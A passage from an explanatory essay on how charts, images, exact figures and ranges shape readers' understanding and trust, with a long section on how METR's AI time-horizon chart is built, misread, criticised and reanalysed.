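For the larger drop, q is about 0.54. Answering 11 gives an error of 0.04, answering 9 gives 0.36, and answering 1 gives 3.1. Because of the logarithms, a miss near 0 or 20 counts for more than an equal miss near the middle. This is sensible because "almost nobody" and "nobody" are very different claims about a drug. In the table, an error ratio below 1 means people with the chart were more accurate.

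| Participants | Drop in illness | Effect of chart on belief in the drug | Error with chart ÷ error without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123, international | 87% to 47% | None clear | 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.98 |
| 164, international | 83% to 63% | None clear | 0.91 | 0.63 to 1.35 |
| 176, international | 83% to 63% | None clear | 0.78 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| 160, United States | 83% to 63% | Lower with chart | 0.97 | 0.69 to 1.42 |

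None of the four experiments found that the chart made people believe in the drug more. In the first, 87% of people with the chart said that the drug reduced illness, compared with 90% of people without it. Dragicevic and Jansen pooled all four experiments and concluded that the chart very likely made the text slightly less persuasive and probably helped understanding a little. The gain in understanding is clear only in the first experiment, where people without the chart had only numbers spelled out in words. It may mostly disappear when the text contains ordinary numerals.

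Many people did badly on the test with or without the chart. In the second experiment, the answers below 10 roughly mirrored those above 10, which suggested that some participants had entered the number of people who would stay healthy. Dragicevic and Jansen replaced the typed answer with a slider that turned small figures of people red, and most of the mirrored pattern disappeared. Without that change, they could have attributed errors caused by a badly designed answer box to a failure to understand the drug.

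It isn't clear why the original result didn't replicate, but the results differ mainly among people who saw no chart. In Tal and Wansink's student experiment, this group rated the drug at 4.66. In the replication, people who read the same text without a chart rated it at about 6.5, which is higher than the 5.75 from Tal and Wansink's chart groups. If the 56 students were spread evenly over the three versions, only about 19 of them read the text alone, so a few unusually sceptical students could have produced much of the effect. Dragicevic and Jansen looked for other explanations and found little support for them. Their American participants came from the same website as Tal and Wansink's first sample. Most also had a strong belief in science, but this did not make the chart more persuasive.

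The negative effect among Americans is also hard to explain. Dragicevic and Jansen wrote to ten participants who had seen the chart and given the drug a surprisingly low rating. Three replied, and two of them said that the drop was too small to call the drug effective and could reflect a small sample or uncontrolled variables. One of the bars was labeled "Control", which may have reminded people that the numbers came from a clinical trial and that trials can go wrong. Three replies can't settle this, but they suggest that a scientific-looking chart can lead readers to question the study behind it.

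### How a chart that repeats the text can still inform

Tal and Wansink called their chart trivial because it contained nothing that wasn't in the text. But two displays can contain the same information and still differ in how much work it takes to use it. For example, MCMXCVIII and 1998 are the same number, but 1998 is easier to subtract from 2026. Psychologists call such displays informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent. Dragicevic and Jansen cite an experiment by Spence in which people judged the relative difference between two quantities about as accurately from two numbers as from two bars, but faster from the bars. A reader who is skimming may skip the comparison if it takes more work.

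Tal and Wansink checked whether their chart helped people understand. About half an hour after the students rated the drug, the researchers asked them by what percentage it reduced illness. Students with and without the chart did about equally well, so the researchers ruled out better understanding as the cause of the chart's effect.

This question mostly tests memory. The answer, twenty, was the only round number in the text, so a student could repeat it without knowing whether the drug was good. The answer is also in percentage points, which confuse people. A fall from 100% to 80% and a fall from 20% to zero are both 20 points, but only the second eliminates the disease. And what the students remembered after half an hour may not reflect what they understood when they gave their ratings. Even as a memory test, the experiment was too small to show that the chart made no difference. Dragicevic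 and Jansen calculated that the true difference in correct answers could lie anywhere from 17 percentage points in favour of the text to 30 in favour of the chart.

Ciccione, Liu and Dehaene (2025), in *The superiority of graphics over text in long-term memory retention*, found that graphs can help people remember a trend without helping them recall the exact values. They gave 92 psychology students a few data points about a social or economic trend, as a graph, a text or a table. Two hours later, students who had seen a graph remembered the general trend better. A separate group of 80 people had to recall the exact values straight away, and the graph gave them no advantage.

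The same problem would arise in testing people on an AI forecast. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 for AGI implies roughly a 40% chance by that year, rather than an even one. Researchers could test recall by asking for the year, and might test understanding by asking in how many of 20 possible futures AGI has arrived by 2050. The answer is about eight, but someone who remembered "2050" perfectly could easily answer ten. A chart that moved more people from ten to eight would have informed them, regardless of its effect on their recall.

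People can understand a claim better without believing it more. In Dragicevic and Jansen's first experiment, the average answer was 9.2 people out of 20 without the chart and 9.1 with it. The chart reduced errors in both directions, so some people learned that the drug was better than they had thought and others that it was worse. This suggests that an informative chart should raise belief when the numbers are strong and lower it when they are weak, whereas a chart that only impresses readers by looking scientific should raise belief in both cases. None of these experiments paired the same chart design with strong and weak results, which could distinguish the two kinds of chart.

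Dragicevic and Jansen propose comparing standardised effect sizes instead. If a chart increases belief much more than it increases understanding, at least some of the extra belief probably comes from its appearance. This test is easier to run, but an insensitive measure of understanding would miss real gains, and researchers would then attribute belief that people had good reason to hold to the chart's appearance.

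### Brain images

Brain scans seem much more likely than bar charts to impress people without informing them. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) gave 156 undergraduates three short articles about made-up brain research, each with a flaw in its reasoning. One concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability because both involve the temporal lobe. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with neither. Students agreed most strongly that the reasoning made sense when the article had a brain image.

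The bar graph did not improve ratings of the article's reasoning, but it raised ratings of how well written the article was from 2.77 to 2.90 on a four-point scale. The brain image raised these to 2.92. This is one of the few direct measurements of how an ordinary chart affects perceived rigor, and it suggests that a chart can make an article seem better written without making its argument seem sounder.

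McCabe and Castel's bar graph showed total activity in the temporal lobe, while their brain image showed where in the lobe the activity was, so the two weren't quite equivalent in information, although McCabe and Castel described them that way. Since the article argued from the similarity between the two activities, matching patches of colour supported its conclusion slightly more than two bars of the same height did. Their second experiment compared brain images with a colourful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance (a two-sided p-value of about 0.07). The largest effect, 0.40 standard deviations, came from a third experiment, in which 108 students read a real BBC article on brain scans as lie detectors and said whether they agreed with its conclusion.

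Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, had planned to build on that third experiment but had trouble reproducing it. They ran it ten times, with 1,971 people including university students, high school students, members of the public and online workers. Five of the experiments included a passage in which experts criticised the article, because the image had oddly seemed to raise agreement more in that version. Combining the new results with the original ones, they estimated that the brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with the original estimate of 0.26. The combined effect is roughly 0.1 standard deviations, and the results did not vary between experiments by more than chance would explain.

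Michael and colleagues tested whether people had become warier of neuroscience since 2008 by repeating the Weisberg experiment on bad explanations five times, with about 800 people. Irrelevant sentences about the brain still made bad explanations more satisfying, by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.4 standard deviations. So neuroscience still swayed people, although the images had little effect. Munoz, writing for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, describes similar results from Hook and Farah, who concluded that neuroscience may persuade people but that the pictures are probably not the reason.

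However, these experiments don't allow a clean comparison between words and images. The lie-detector article was already full of neuroscience, which may have influenced readers enough to leave little for the image to add. The two sets of experiments also measured different things, agreement in one and satisfaction in the other. A fair comparison would add either a sentence or a picture to a text with no neuroscience in it.

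In some settings, images that provide no evidence for a claim can affect whether people believe it. People are more likely to accept "turtles are deaf" when a photo of a turtle appears beside it, probably because the photo makes the statement easier to think about and they take that ease as a sign of truth. Michael and colleagues suggest that a scan of the frontal lobes doesn't have this effect because most people can't connect it to anything they know. But even familiar images don't always have an effect. *Pictures Are Not Always Worth a Thousand Words* (Whitehead, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments on correcting scientific misconceptions, such as the belief that encephalitis is an inflammation of the liver. Adding a simple picture of a liver or a brain, with or without a red cross or a green tick, didn't change how well the corrections worked. The written corrections were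 already clear and effective, so there may have been little room for the pictures to improve them.

KNKX (2013) describes research by Schweitzer and colleagues suggesting that brain images may persuade people when the images are prominent and people have few better ways to judge the research. Readers of AI forecasts often have few better ways to judge them too. This is a reason to run the experiment with AI forecasts, but it isn't evidence of what the result would be.

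### Charts, tables and prior attitudes

Most charts in AI forecasts show data that the text doesn't repeat, so a better comparison is between a chart and a table of the same numbers. Pandey and colleagues made this comparison in a 2014 experiment with 720 Americans, which Fratamico (2014) describes step by step in *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization*. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, read evidence for it in charts or tables, and then rated their agreement again. The claims were that violent video games do not contribute to youth violence, that lowering corporate income tax creates jobs, and that imprisonment does not reduce crime.

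Pandey and colleagues found that charts were about 8% more persuasive than tables among people without strong views, but tables were more persuasive among people who initially opposed the claim. Dragicevic and Jansen found a similar pattern in their American sample, where the chart did relatively worse among people who doubted that a drug company could prevent colds at all. Nobody has a good explanation for this. Opponents may see a chart as an attempt to sell them something, but feel that they can draw their own conclusions from a table. The pattern would matter for AI forecasts, because a chart that persuades undecided readers could put off the sceptics the forecaster most wants to reach. However, Pandey and colleagues argued for each claim in only one direction, so the pattern may partly reflect the particular claims and the people who disagreed with them.

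They also left open whether charts persuaded people by conveying more information or just by looking persuasive. The answer matters because a reader can understand the numbers better and still be wrong to find them convincing. For example, part of their evidence on video games was that US sales quadrupled between 1995 and 2008 while juvenile crime fell. A chart makes these trends easy to take in, but they are weak evidence about whether games cause violence, since many other things changed over those years. The same problem arises in any AI forecast that includes a clear chart of a trend that doesn't support the forecast's conclusion.

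Charts can still correct factual errors. The World Economic Forum's *Charts change hearts and minds better than words do* (2018) covers experiments by the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler in which charts reduced misperceptions. More recent experiments suggest that readers need to do something with the chart. *Active Engagement with Graphs Improves the Long-Term Efficacy of Fact-Checks* (Spearing, Swire-Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested fact-checks with and without graphs on 471 people. Graphs alone made the fact-checks more memorable but did not consistently help people tell accurate headlines from misleading ones. Adding a multiple-choice question to the graph did help, and the improvement was still there four weeks later. A forecaster could easily do the same by asking readers to answer a question from the chart before reading on.

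The text around a chart may affect readers even when the data stay the same. In *Comparing the Emotional Impact of Thematic Versus Episodic Framing in Visualization Text* (2026), people saw the same data relevant to gun control with different text. Text about a specific event made the communicator seem more in favour of gun control. The framing strongly changed people's emotions but had no direct effect on their policy views. By analogy, introducing a chart of AI progress with a story about one alarming incident might make the forecaster seem like a campaigner, even if it didn't change readers' own views.

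### Compared with words and equations

A chart's style can change how credible it seems. In *Visualizing Trust*, Song, Cho and colleagues compared charts of the same data and found that colour made the message more credible than greyscale did, while hand-drawn lettering and cartoon bars made it less credible. The paper is inconsistent about bars made from pictures of real objects, which raise credibility according to its abstract and lower it according to its opening figure. It also cites earlier work in which adding a static chart made news articles more credible. In the interviews for *Visualization Vibes* (2025), one person took a beautiful design as a sign of corporate lies, and others took clumsy designs as a sign of good intentions. A forecasting group's slick website might therefore impress some readers and make others suspicious.

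Not every technical visual makes work look more rigorous. The bar graph in McCabe and Castel's experiment did not, and brain images had very little effect on agreement. The evidence is stronger for irrelevant words, and the Bennett and McLaughlin meta-analysis also found a larger effect for written neuroscience than for images. But the size of the gap depends on which experiments one compares. Irrelevant neuroscience had an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations for the bad explanations that Michael and colleagues used, but only about 0.13 in the 2015 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, which also included good explanations. The effect of the brain image was nearly as large, at 0.1. Eriksson's equation had an effect of about 0.2, but only in one experiment, and the impressive first result for Tal and Wansink's chart did not hold up in a later attempt to repeat it.

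The difference may arise because readers who assume everything in a text is relevant can mistake a sentence or an equation for a step in the argument. They are less likely to make that mistake with a picture beside the text, and a bar chart of two numbers is too simple to seem profound. If this explanation is right, the visuals most likely to make an AI forecast seem more rigorous than it is are those that work like a step in the argument, such as a model diagram with dozens of boxes and arrows that readers can't follow. Nobody has tested such a diagram. Forecasters who leave out ordinary charts for fear of unduly impressing readers are guarding against an effect that four replications failed to find, and they may be giving up a small gain in readers' understanding.

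## How trend charts of AI progress are read

METR's time-horizon chart is probably the best-known trend chart in AI forecasting. It plots each AI system's time horizon, usually for a 50% success rate, against the system's release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the time by the same factor, and the points rise along a roughly straight line. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the New York Times compared the trend to Moore's law and that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development.

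The bar charts in the drug experiments only repeated two numbers from the text, whereas readers of the METR chart have no other source for its numbers and can hardly check them. Each number in the METR chart is the output of a statistical model.

### How METR makes a point

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR starts with a set of tasks, now 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from a few seconds to about 30 hours. A program scores each attempt.

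Next, METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. For the 29% of tasks without a usable measurement, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

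An AI system then tries each task about six times. People at METR check suspicious runs in case the system cheated, and rescore them if it did. METR then fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%. A more capable system has a higher α. β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. Setting the left side to zero gives the point on the chart:

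time horizon = 2^(α/β)

Suppose a hypothetical system has a time horizon of five hours and a β of 0.5. The curve predicts it will succeed at 76% of one-hour tasks and 38% of ten-hour tasks. Its predicted success rate reaches 80% only on tasks that take a person about 44 minutes or less. METR publishes 80% horizons too, so the same test results can put a system at five hours on one chart and at 44 minutes on another.

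The curve is a convenient summary, but nobody has shown that AI systems' failures follow it as tasks get longer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical puzzles, warns that the resulting horizons depend on the kind of task and on which people set the human times.

METR (2026) calculates the confidence interval last. It repeatedly draws a random sample of task families (groups of similar tasks), then of tasks within them, then of attempts at each task. It refits the curve to each sample and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

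The ranges have widened because the newest systems succeed at most of the tasks, and locating the 50% point requires failures. In January 2026 METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had measured human times for only five of the 31. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the chart, now says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A reader who looks only at the dots can't tell this, since a dot at 16 hours looks as definite as one at four minutes.

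### What the line adds

In a second calculation, METR fits a straight trend line to the logarithms of the time horizons by release date. The slope determines the doubling time.

If a system has a time horizon of five hours and the trend continues for two years, a doubling time of seven months gives a horizon of 5 × 2^(24/7), or about 54 hours, which is more than a working week. A doubling time of four months gives 5 × 2^6 = 320 hours, or eight working weeks.

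METR's data on AI time horizons give different doubling times depending on the years covered. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days (seven months) historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 update, gives the trend as yearly growth, about 3.3 times a year on the old trend and 10 times on the recent one.

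The further someone extends the trend line, the more the choice of doubling time matters. *AI Doubling Rate*, a teaching page, starts from five hours in November 2025 and uses a seven-month doubling time to reach 1,280 hours, or eight months of work, in July 2030. With a four-month doubling time, the same calculation gives about 82,000 hours, or 41 years of work. A time horizon of 41 years may not mean anything, because METR's tasks are self-contained and people don't do 41-year projects alone.

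Chart designers also choose the shape of the trend. METR uses an exponential because it fitted the original data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because the data showed no sign of the slowdown expected from an S-shaped curve. But Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to the newer data and found that they matched past results equally well but gave very different forecasts. Whether growth will be faster than exponential is a large part of the dispute over AI 2027. A designer who draws only one curve picks one forecast, and most readers won't see the others.

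A forecaster can also read the trend line correctly and still make a poor forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 14 forecast of the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent growth looked faster, and gave 40 hours as the 80th percentile. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative.

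### What people get wrong about it

People at METR have had to correct many misreadings of their graph. Sydney Von Arx of METR told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph" for its February 2026 article *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes her remark at the start of a list of myths about the graph. A month before the article appeared, Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the graph's main authors, published a set of corrections.

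The hours in a five-hour time horizon are how long a task takes a person. An AI system that succeeds at the task is usually several times faster. The most natural misreading is that an AI system can work on its own for five hours.

METR's time-horizon chart is based mainly on software tasks, but some readers take it to cover work in general. Kwa writes that time horizons are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks, partly because AI systems perceive screens poorly. For making coffee in the real world, Kwa put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about two minutes. Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and no colleagues. The people who set the human times were also new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who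 already knew the project would probably need less time. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of the chart far exceed what AI systems manage on real research tasks inside companies.

People also mistake a 50% success rate for reliability. Kwa points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that METR would need about 300 very varied tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon. A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that the system always completes with tasks that it never does. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is more useful to a manager than an even chance at every task, but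 only if she can learn which tasks fall into which group.

News coverage also misreads the trend itself. According to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), AI is "getting twice as good" about every seven months, but the trend measures the length of task AI can complete. Kwa notes that doubling this length does not double how much work people can automate, because the remaining failures may take longer to fix. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as a thermometer does when each degree marks the same increase in temperature. If so, nobody can say that one AI system is twice as good as another, and words such as "leap" and "plateau" partly describe the measure chosen.

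Most of these mistakes come from the unit, hours of human work. METR chose it because it is easy to grasp, but a reader who sees "5 hours" next to the name of an AI system will guess what it means without looking for a definition. An abstract score of 153 would cause fewer misreadings, but probably fewer people would look at it.

### Logarithmic axes and exponential growth

A logarithmic axis can make a large difference look small. The gap between the two extrapolations above, to 54 and 320 hours, takes up 83% of the height of a linear axis that runs from zero to 320 hours, but about 13% of the height of a logarithmic axis that runs from one second to 320 hours.

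In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed Americans the same COVID-19 death counts on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. When asked which of two weeks had more deaths, 84% of those who saw the linear axis answered correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions and had different policy preferences.

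*Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments* (Ryan and Evers, 2020) found that logarithmic charts made people see COVID-19 as less dangerous and support fewer measures against it. Explaining the axis reduced the effect but did not remove it. However, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement* (Sevi and colleagues, 2020), a Canadian experiment, found no effect on support for confinement. The evidence that logarithmic charts impair comprehension therefore looks fairly solid, but their effect on policy views is uncertain.

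Logarithmic axes do help with one task, continuing an exponential trend. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, gave people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 and asked for a value several steps ahead. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps after 148 the series reaches about 22,000. It was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. This underestimation is called exponential growth bias, and neither instructions about exponential growth nor daily experience of it improved the answers.

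Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested how 521 people extended trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the points were noisy. The error was smaller among people who knew more mathematics. It was also smaller when the axis was logarithmic, which turns the exponential curve into a straight line, and when people saw a smooth curve instead of scattered points.

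The same bias would lead a reader to underestimate the METR trend. Someone who knows that the time horizon rose from 2.5 to 5 hours in seven months, and expects it to keep gaining 2.5 hours every seven months, will predict about 14 hours in two years instead of 54. A logarithmic chart with a drawn line should prevent that mistake. It should also make it easier to see whether growth has sped up, because a shorter doubling time appears as a bend. On a linear axis, every system from before 2024 appears close to zero, and steady exponential growth looks like a sudden acceleration. But a linear chart is probably better for readers who want to know how many hours separate two systems. Nobody seems to have tested either version of METR's chart on readers, and findings from the 2020 charts of deaths may not apply to it, because readers already understood what a death was but need to have a time horizon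 explained.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that Americans in March 2020 thought of the virus as growing in a straight line. Telling people to avoid this error raised their estimates of its growth and their support for distancing. A forecaster might try the same with AI, but AI progress has no formula that fixes the right answer, as laboratory problems do. A reader who guesses 30 hours instead of 54 may have done the arithmetic badly, or may expect the trend to slow down. Teaching people about exponential growth corrects only the arithmetic, and anyone who concludes from it that the trend must continue is mistaken.

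### Witkin's criticism

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, Witkin argues that the chart can't support any meaningful conclusion. Witkin also argues that its success shows how easily flawed research wins over experts if it lends "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative". This second argument concerns perceived rigor as well as METR's method, and it holds only if the method is as weak as Witkin thinks.

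One complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR scored its tasks for messiness, meaning how much they shared features of real work such as having to avoid a single costly mistake. No system in the original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that AI systems do worse on messy ones, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the tasks from the largest group had solutions publicly available online, which AI systems may have seen in training.

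The harsher complaint is about how METR measured the time people take to complete the tasks. METR recruited most of the participants through its employees' professional networks and had about three successful attempts per task. It also paid participants by the hour, which Witkin says rewarded them for being slow. The fastest person on each task did get a bonus equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time, but Witkin considers the chance of winning it too small to matter.

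It isn't obvious that paying people by the hour lengthened METR's task times. Suppose that three equally fast people earn $80 an hour on a task that takes two hours on average. The speed bonus is $160, so a one-in-three chance of it is worth about $53. Taking an extra half hour earns $40 and probably forfeits that chance, so it isn't worthwhile, though taking an extra hour would be. The stronger evidence that the times are too long is METR's own finding that engineers who already knew a codebase were 5 to 18 times faster on its tasks than the people METR had hired. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert at work, and interprets them as times for somebody new to the project.

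METR did not comment before Transformer published the essay. Kwa's corrections defend the trend without mentioning Witkin. Kwa argues that errors in the human times shouldn't change the doubling time much, even if they are worse for long tasks, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. In response to an earlier version of this argument, Witkin says the times may be inflated more for long tasks than for short ones, which would make the true trend shallower.

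A made-up case shows how much this could matter. Suppose that time horizons appear to have risen 10,000-fold with a doubling time of seven months, but METR's times are right for the shortest tasks and ten times too long for the longest. The true rise is then 1,000-fold and the true doubling time is 9.3 months, which is slower but still fast exponential growth. The same kind of error distorts the doubling time more over a short period. If horizons appear to rise tenfold in a year but a growing overestimate makes the true rise only fivefold, the doubling time goes from 3.6 months to 5.2. Kwa concedes something like this, citing a colleague's point that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

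### Reanalyses in late 2026

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested part of this dispute. METR calculates its confidence intervals as if the times humans take to complete the tasks were known exactly, and Witkin had predicted that intervals for those times would be enormous. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. This widened the intervals around AI systems' time horizons by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

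The time horizons were less stable. If the people who attempted METR's tasks were all unusually slow or fast, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a reading of five hours could be anywhere from about two to eleven hours. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because when a person gives up after three hours, the task probably takes longer than that. Witkin had expected this correction to lower them. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, but this has not been tested because METR has not released the necessary data.

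A factor of 2.3 changes a forecast date less than it might seem to. It equals 1.2 doublings, or about eight months of progress with a seven-month doubling time and five months with a four-month one. The choice of years used to fit the trend line matters more. Going from five hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 35 months at the slower rate and 20 months at the faster one. A reader of the chart would do better to check which points the line was fitted to than to focus on the much-discussed dispute over who METR hired.

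Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the other half of the calculation, the curve that converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's curve with a flexible one and used item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised tests, which estimates both test-takers' ability and question difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They applied it to 26 AI systems and all 228 tasks.

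Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time people needed for a task, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. An AI system that could do three-minute tasks could therefore do 30-minute tasks with little improvement, while going from 30 minutes to five hours was much harder. Both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji had told MIT Technology Review that longer tasks aren't necessarily harder.

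The flexible model was better than METR's approach at predicting results on tasks it had not been fitted to, on all twelve measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems the two methods nearly agree, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also found that their estimates of each system's ability, which don't use the flexible conversion into minutes, match METR's time horizons almost perfectly once rescaled. So METR's points may be a good measure of ability on these tasks even where their values in minutes are inaccurate.

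Their result also complicates extending the trend line, however. The flat stretch went unnoticed until someone looked for it, and tasks that take a month or a year may not follow the pattern of shorter ones. There could be another flat stretch, where time horizons rise quickly with little real progress, or a steep one, where horizons stall while AI systems keep improving.

METR has moved towards tasks that are harder to score. The full title of its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, AI systems had to design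 new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, AI systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results are compatible with continued progress on open-ended work. METR rated recent systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas the best systems a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But a trend line can't be drawn from two verbal ratings a year apart, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Readers therefore get a biased picture, because people share striking charts of progress that a program can score automatically rather than written descriptions of progress that needs human judgment.

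### The same points with other lines

On November 5 METR had published a different chart, which shows how much a drawn line can contribute to readers' judgments. The chart, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), plots an index that summarises AI systems' results on many benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz adds that the report moved many people towards earlier dates. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders had to rely heavily on the chart.

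dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, worried that the trend lines framed the data too strongly and had Claude redraw the chart in several ways. One version had no lines. Others included only public systems, or only the Opus series. In another, dprkay fitted a sudden jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos systems appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This matched the points quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to allow for a delay before better AI speeds up research, gave 1.69 times.

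METR had drawn a change of slope with no jump, and argued that a jump alone could not explain the data. The difference matters for forecasts because progress after a one-off jump continues at its old rate from a higher level, whereas a steeper slope brings every later milestone closer. dprkay still came close to METR's conclusion, guessing that progress was now about twice as fast but had been only about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026, and acknowledged that the whole pattern might be noise.

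Redrawing a chart shows that its points can be read in several ways, but not which reading people would reach on their own. The scatterplot experiments suggest that lines influence readers, since people continued an exponential trend better from a smooth curve than from noisy points. The curve in those experiments was correct by design, but an incorrect one would presumably influence readers too. Researchers could test this by showing each of dprkay's versions to a different group and asking where the next year's systems will fall. The spread between the groups' answers would measure how much the line affects people's forecasts.

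## Exact figures, ranges and the wording of survey questions

Many people see an AI forecast only as a single year or percentage copied from a longer report. Without the chart or the argument, they can judge the number by little except its form and source. They also don't see the question the forecasters answered, and its wording can move the forecast date in an expert survey by decades.

### Precise numbers and ranges

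Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues found in 2014 that people thought someone who gave an exact estimate was more confident than someone who gave a round one, and were more willing to take the advice of the person who gave the exact estimate. This inference is often sensible. A colleague who says a meeting starts at 10:10 has probably checked, and one who says "around ten" may not have. But the inference fails when the figure comes from a calculation, because a computer will print as many digits as anyone asks for.

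AI forecasts often give dates more precisely than the forecasters' uncertainty warrants. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put half of the probability for AGI between 2039 and 2065 (assuming it arrives before 2100). That averages about two percentage points a year, so moving the forecast by a month would usually change the probability that AGI has arrived by a given date by about 0.2 points. No expert can judge a probability that finely. Forecasters still name specific months, and AI 2027 has a year in its title, which may make its authors seem surer of the date than they were.

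The obvious remedy is to give a range. Van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that stating uncertainty only slightly reduced people's trust in the numbers and their source, which may reassure forecasters who worry that a range makes them look ignorant. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, they showed 5,780 people facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. They added uncertainty either as a numerical range or as a verbal statement that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, and trust fell mostly when it was verbal.

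Gaertig and Simmons found in 2018 that people dislike unconfident advisers more than uncertain advice. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure", but not to those who gave a range or a probability. When choosing between advisers, they picked the one who gave uncertain advice more often than the one who gave certain advice.

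So a forecaster can probably write "between 2039 and 2065" without losing much trust, but may lose some by adding "though I really don't know", even though with AGI the second statement may be the more honest one. The results may not carry over to ranges this wide. A margin of a few points around an official statistic suggests careful measurement, but a 26-year range that covers only half of the probability might suggest that the forecaster has no idea. The endpoints of a range can also be as falsely precise as a single date, since nobody knows that 2065 is a better endpoint than 2060.

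### Words and numbers for probability

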